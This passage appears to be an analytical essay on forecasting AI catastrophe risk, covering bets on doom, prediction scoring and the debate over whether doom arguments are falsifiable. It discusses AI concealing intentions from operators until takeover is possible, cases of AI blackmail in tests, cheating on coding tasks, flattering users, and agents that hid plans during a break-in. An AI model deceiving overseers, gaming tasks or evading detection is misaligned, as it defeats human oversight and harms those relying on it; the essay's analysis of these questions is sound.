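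But a skeptic can reach 0.1% without disputing any particular step. He might accept 85% for each and then discount the conclusion because long arguments about the future often contain unnoticed mistakes. If he thinks the risk is negligible when the argument is flawed, he reaches 0.1% by giving the argument about a 1 in 200 chance of being sound. He and the pessimist could then agree on every near-term question about AI.

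Comments from both camps fit this explanation. Gus, a skeptic, objected to risk assessments "based on thought experiments not evidence". Stella, a concerned participant summarizing the other side's case, wrote that arguments with many steps, vague concepts and no direct empirical evidence are often wrong. The skeptics' forecasts also fit, since discovering dangerous capabilities would have moved their median estimate much more than a theoretical solution to alignment would.

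A general difference in trust may explain this, but that is still a conjecture because all of the evidence comes from one debate. If the difference is general, the camps should also make different predictions on subjects unrelated to AI. Researchers could give both groups multi-step arguments from physics, medicine or economics, ask whether a forthcoming experiment will confirm each conclusion, and see which group is more accurate.

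### Why bets on the end of the world pay badly

Because optimists and pessimists rarely disagree about near-term events, some people have bet on the catastrophe itself. A pessimist cannot collect after the world ends, so the optimist has to pay first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date.

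But this bet is very close to a loan. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since people would not repay their mortgages after the end of the world either. Sumner thought it made sense only as a way for two well-known thinkers to put their predictions on record.

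Sumner's point means that we can infer little from the terms about what Yudkowsky believed. If he could have borrowed the $100 elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030, or nothing if the world ended. That loan would be better for him however likely he thought the catastrophe was. Few people can borrow at that rate for 13 years without collateral, so the wager may have been a reasonable loan for him, but whether it was depends on his credit rather than his view of AI.

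Yudkowsky also said that his offer to bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. He had lost two bets in 2016, on AlphaGo and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's success by having him bet on the world's survival.

The optimist also has a problem, because he has to wait years for his money. One commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the most important uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember and settle the bet. A borrower who expects the world to end also has less reason to save for repayment.

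In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Because the bet runs for less than four years, Colbourn is in effect paying more than 18% interest a year above inflation. These terms are much worse than the ones Yudkowsky accepted, so the bet is somewhat better evidence that Colbourn expects a catastrophe soon, although he may also value the publicity.

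Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to borrow heavily to enjoy the last years, and that people who took their pessimism seriously would do so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe within a few years, but it doesn't work against someone who puts the risk at 20% by 2100. Spread evenly, that risk is about 0.3% a year, which would justify paying only about 0.3 percentage points more interest. Many pessimists would also rather spend money on preventing a catastrophe than on enjoying the time before it.

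Colbourn's views are unusual enough to produce a near-term disagreement. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet that runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom from it was about 90%. His opponent guessed that the annual risk of human extinction over the next ten years was about one in ten million.

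If people are still alive in 2030, the credit Caplan deserves will depend on how likely his rival thought catastrophe was by then. He would gain about one bit against someone who gave it a 50% chance, but only about 0.03 bits against a pessimist who gave it 2% and expected most of the danger later.

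## Whether the convergence counts against either side

Optimists and pessimists can make the same near-term forecasts for reasons unrelated to who is right about the danger. Critics of the pessimists still object that if a view makes no distinctive prediction until the catastrophe arrives, nobody can test it in time.

Christiano raised a mild version of this objection in 2021, after Yudkowsky said that both of them would extrapolate the same trends for the early years. Christiano replied that if they really agreed, Yudkowsky shouldn't say in five years, "and see how much the world looked like I said?" He also thought that bad near-term forecasts would count against his own beliefs about powerful AI, because those beliefs came from models he also used for near-term questions. If Yudkowsky's beliefs had no such connection, near-term events couldn't count for or against them.

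Christiano was right that matching forecasts earn neither side any credit, but this doesn't show that either view is false.

Yudkowsky's view is also partly testable. In the discussion of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Suppose Christiano gave such a doubling a 70% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 5%. If it happened, Christiano would gain log₂ (70 ÷ 5), or about 3.8 bits, relative to Yudkowsky. So a long boom could count heavily against Yudkowsky's view, but few events before the catastrophe could strongly support it. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that worldviews are usually "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

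### Credit for predictions that nobody scored

In May 2022, the pseudonymous writer Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. According to Jotto999, people who want credit as forecasters must make predictions that are:

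- on record in advance;
- clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened;
- in the form of numerical probabilities;
- numerous enough to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

Jotto999 was reacting partly to Yudkowsky's posts about Metaculus. In April 2022, after the platform's forecast date for a weak form of general AI had moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky wondered publicly what Metaculus users would predict the forecast to be in three years. A month later, the date moved closer by about as much again, and he claimed a successful advance prediction.

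Other commenters on Jotto999's post disagreed. Eli Tyre pointed out that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter thought the forecast was so volatile that most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year drop at some point within three years. Its later movements support this. The median date for general AI was 2036 at one point in July 2022, 2043 in September, and later 2038, so a prediction of a five-year move in either direction would have been right.

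Kokotajlo thought the post was unfair to Yudkowsky, who had claimed better judgment about AI but had not claimed to have a scored record. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo likewise said he thought his own forecasts about general AI were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, though he expected to do worse on other subjects. Nobody could check this because most of the questions about general AI had not resolved.

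Yudkowsky had also said that he did better than the economist Robin Hanson in their old debate about whether AI would improve explosively. He did on some points. Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a database of hand-written knowledge, well before it could use ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. But Christiano noted that the debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world with AI, and by 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars.

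A participant, Habryka, replied that small teams still led the field, guessing that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, another commenter counted 290 listed contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view. The exchange made progress because someone found a number to check, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had forecast that number in 2008.

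Unscored failures have the same weaknesses as evidence that unscored successes do. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* uses past examples to criticize Yudkowsky's record. Its author had formed a low opinion of that record while reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists. He later acknowledged that how he found the examples affects how representative they are, and that the post did not explain this process. One critic accused Jotto999 of a double standard for welcoming this list of failures while refusing to count Yudkowsky's successes. Jotto999 replied that it is reasonable to point out the apparent mistakes of people who suggest they have predicted well but have no scored record.

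That is a reasonable rebuttal, but it can't show that Yudkowsky forecasts worse than his critics. The clearest scored comparison between him and a rival is still the single bit he won on the olympiad.

### What good behavior by today's AI shows

A more recent version of the charge concerns the behavior of AI systems. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Erdil had taken part in the 2023 dialogue on timelines. The three now run Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world.

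The book argues that current training methods will produce AIs with goals very different from ours, and that such AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an example of a hostile superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They also argue that the evidence so far is against the book, because millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training did not cover and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

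It is hard to argue both that the theory is untestable and that the good behavior of today's AIs counts against it. Their behavior can count against the theory only if the theory predicts something about today's AIs. If it predicts that they will plot against us, then it is testable and is failing the test.

Pessimists answer that a weak AI has no reason to attempt a takeover. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that no known model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. Yudkowsky gave a more detailed version in his 2021 discussion with Christiano, transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but an AI that is certain it can hide everything may act. The two could differ only slightly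 in ability, and until an AI acted, its operators would see a well-behaved system and be pleased with it.

If this is correct, good behavior by current AIs is only weak evidence for optimism. Suppose a pessimist gives a 97% chance that nobody catches a current AI plotting to kill everyone, and an optimist gives 99.9%. If nobody catches one, that is about 0.04 bits of evidence for the optimist. Millions of conversations don't provide millions of times as much evidence, because a weak model with a reason to behave well in one of them probably has the same reason in the others.

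Barnett and colleagues think such reasoning could justify suspicion of anyone. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we dismiss the idea unless we have specific evidence for it. We can do this because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other. We have no similar record for AIs that could get away with causing harm, so the two sides disagree partly about how suspicious to be at the start.

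The pessimists also have a consistency problem. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehavior as support for their theory, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. By the coherence rule, if seeing such behavior should raise someone's estimate of the danger, not seeing it should have lowered that estimate. Suppose their theory gave such misbehavior a 90% chance of appearing by 2025 and a rival theory gave it 60%. Seeing it would favor the pessimists by 0.58 bits, but its absence would have favored their rivals by 2 bits. One reader of the debate doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares would have changed their minds if none of the cases had occurred. If he is right, they can't consistently count the cases as support for their theory.

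The two sides also disagree about what the cases show. Barnett and colleagues call the behavior distinctly human. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, a real person with real followers. S.K. replies that almost no ordinary person would start playing Hitler because of a badly worded instruction, and that another model's obsession with spirals is not human at all. Nobody had specified in advance which behavior would count as human or alien, so each side could classify the cases to suit itself.

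### Predicting the end without predicting the path

Yudkowsky's defenders also argue that we can sometimes predict where a process will end without predicting how it will get there. One of them compared this to space travel, where physics could show that people would one day be able to send a probe to the Moon long before anyone could say when, or what rockets would be like five years later. A critic answered that such a view doesn't constrain what its holder expects to see from one year to the next.

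Chess is a simple case where the defense works. If a novice plays a master, we can be almost certain who will win, although we can't predict the moves. In the standard rating system, a player's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)), where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For a novice rated 800 playing a master rated 2200, this is about 0.0003, or roughly one win in 3,000 games.

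But we are confident about this game because we have evidence from outside it. Players have recorded a great many games, and the ratings summarize who beat whom. The rules also guarantee that the master wins only if the novice loses. The Moon prediction had similar support because astronomers had tested the laws of motion on planets for centuries before anyone built a suitable rocket.

The argument about AI has less support of this kind. There is plenty of evidence that greater ability helps in a contest, but people dispute whether there will be one. The rules of chess make the players opponents, whereas powerful AI would be our opponent only if its training gave it goals that conflict with our survival.

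Yudkowsky and Soares support that step by comparing training with evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream, a taste that would have been hard to predict from the pressure to survive and reproduce. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual training method for AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, and that people raised to believe lending at interest is wrong do come to believe it.

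The objection weakens the comparison with evolution but doesn't show that training produces the intended goals. One reader replied that many different goals could fit the same training data, however finely the method adjusts the network. S.K. notes that societies have long taught people to avoid sex outside marriage, with mixed results, and that OpenAI's training once produced a model that flattered users in violation of the company's guidelines. These examples show that developers sometimes get something other than what they wanted, but not that the result will usually be lethal.

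A prediction about how something ends usually implies some signs along the way. In the chess example, we can't predict the moves, but we can predict that the novice will be losing by the middle of the game. Yudkowsky's argument about concealment is a reason AI might be an exception, just as a chess hustler might lose on purpose until the stakes are high enough. AI could be like this, but then we can't learn anything from the early games, and we need other evidence that the player is a hustler.

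The record of long-range prediction is also poor. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls reviewing well-known futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding that both their results and their reasoning were generally wrong. Many people have felt sure of an endpoint and been mistaken, so the claim that endpoints can be easier to predict doesn't help much until someone shows that a particular endpoint is one of the easy ones.

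### What ordinary years earn the skeptics

The same standard limits how much credit skeptics can claim. Most pessimists also expect people to survive the years before AI becomes very powerful. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe in each of those years at 0.1%, and a skeptic puts it at practically zero. Each year without a catastrophe then provides about 0.0014 bits of evidence for the skeptic's view, so it would take almost 700 such years to accumulate one bit.

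A very low estimate is also a long-range prediction. To put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, a person must be confident about how AI will develop over most of a century, how people will respond and how hard humanity is to kill. No skeptic has a scored record on questions like these. Jotto999 argued that estimates of extinction near 99% overstate the odds by a factor of about 1,000. He relied on forecasters who had earned good records on other questions, so he had to assume that their skill carries over to this one.

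His correction is also less reassuring than it sounds, because someone can reject near-certainty of doom and still be far from the skeptics' estimate. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Dividing those odds by 1,000 gives a probability of about 9%, which is 75 times the median skeptic's estimate at the end of the 2023 study.

Skeptics could make their view easier to test by predicting what happens as AI becomes more capable. Barnett and colleagues say that models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. If so, agents should seriously misbehave less often per hour of work, even as they become more capable. The break-in at Hugging Face came after their essay and looks bad for this prediction, but a single incident can't establish a rate. The break-in also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's account of concealment very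 well, because the agents hid their plans but acted when they couldn't avoid eventually being discovered.

### Whether short-run accuracy carries over to 2100

Jotto999 argues that performance on short-term questions is some evidence of long-term judgment. He asks readers to imagine two groups, only one of which is well calibrated on three-year questions about AI (events its members call 70% likely, for example, happen about 70% of the time). Both groups may do no better than chance on 30-year questions, but if anyone does better, they are more likely to come from the first group. He also cites the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, for the finding that people get better at putting probabilities into words with practice, and he thinks that expertise usually gives forecasters only a small advantage.

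This is a good argument for keeping score, and a forecaster who can't tell 10% from 40% on easy questions probably can't on hard ones either. But it supports only a small adjustment. Suppose the correlation between short-run and long-run accuracy is 0.2. A forecaster who is one standard deviation better than average in the short run should be about 0.2 standard deviations better in the long run. The most and least accurate groups in the 2022 tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so their expected long-run difference is less than 0.04 standard deviations.

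Most things change little in three years, so people who assume that little will change will usually score well on short-run questions. The same assumption would be a serious mistake over 75 years if AI does transform the world. But people who often expect dramatic change have usually been wrong, and a long deadline doesn't excuse all of their errors.

A short-run question can measure something other than insight into AI. David Johnston, a Metaculus forecaster, had predicted that a single system would meet the platform's criteria for weak general AI in 2034. He mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. He moved his forecast to 2026 after DeepMind announced Gato, which did both. His doubt was sensible and relevant, but it was about what researchers would find interesting. Someone could be excellent at judging that and know nothing about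 whether a much more powerful AI would be safe.

Specialized knowledge might carry over better than general skill, as Kokotajlo suggested about his own forecasts. The tournament gives this only slight support, because its experts' lead on AI did not extend to climate technology, and accuracy was not significantly linked to estimates of risk. On present evidence, a good short-run record is a reason to listen to someone about 2100, but it can't justify trusting an estimate of either 20% or 0.12%.

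### Deciding without an early test

Governments and companies have to decide how to treat AI before anyone can settle the argument. S.K. argues that if superintelligent AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, it would be wrong to build it until the chance of killing everyone was negligible. This case for precaution is persuasive if people can still have the utopia later, but weaker if delay would do great harm or if a less careful developer would build the AI anyway.

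In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting record. He regards signs that AI systems are aware of their situation as symptoms of something very complex inside them, which people can't fully explain or predict. He finds this frightening whether or not the systems are conscious. But this ignorance can't support a confident prediction of either doom or safety.

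Barnett and colleagues argue for waiting for demonstrations. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and making changes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this will fail for superintelligence, because every safety method must work the first time it faces an AI able to kill us. Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be a sharp boundary between AIs that can kill us and those that can't. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They think people should be able to notice and correct problems while AIs are at a similar stage. They also think an extreme claim with so little evidence is a poor guide to policy.

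People can learn from mistakes only if they notice and survive them. People survived the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents had worked unnoticed for two months. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that a smaller disaster need not come before a large one. Nobody had to fly a small plane into a building and kill 100 people before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The choice therefore depends on how likely a clear warning is, as well as on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the cost of acting early, and that acting would prevent it, either now or after a timely warning. If we ignore the cost of acting later, early action is worthwhile when:

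risk of catastrophe × chance of no timely warning × 100 > 1

| Chance of a timely warning before a catastrophe | Risk above which early action is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 70% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

With a 70% chance of a warning, an onlooker who trusted the two camps of the 2023 study equally would put the risk at about 10% and act early. The onlooker would still act early if they gave the concerned camp's 20% estimate only about a sixth of the weight. With a 99% chance of a warning, waiting would make sense however high the risk was.

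The factor of 100 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. Someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than delay could justify early action against almost any danger, however weak the evidence for it. So Barnett and colleagues' demand for evidence still matters even if we accept the case for precaution in principle.

People who prefer to wait should also say in advance what demonstration would persuade them to act. The median skeptic in 2023 said that a finding of dangerous autonomous capabilities would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1%. By the figures in the table, 1% would still be too low for them to act.
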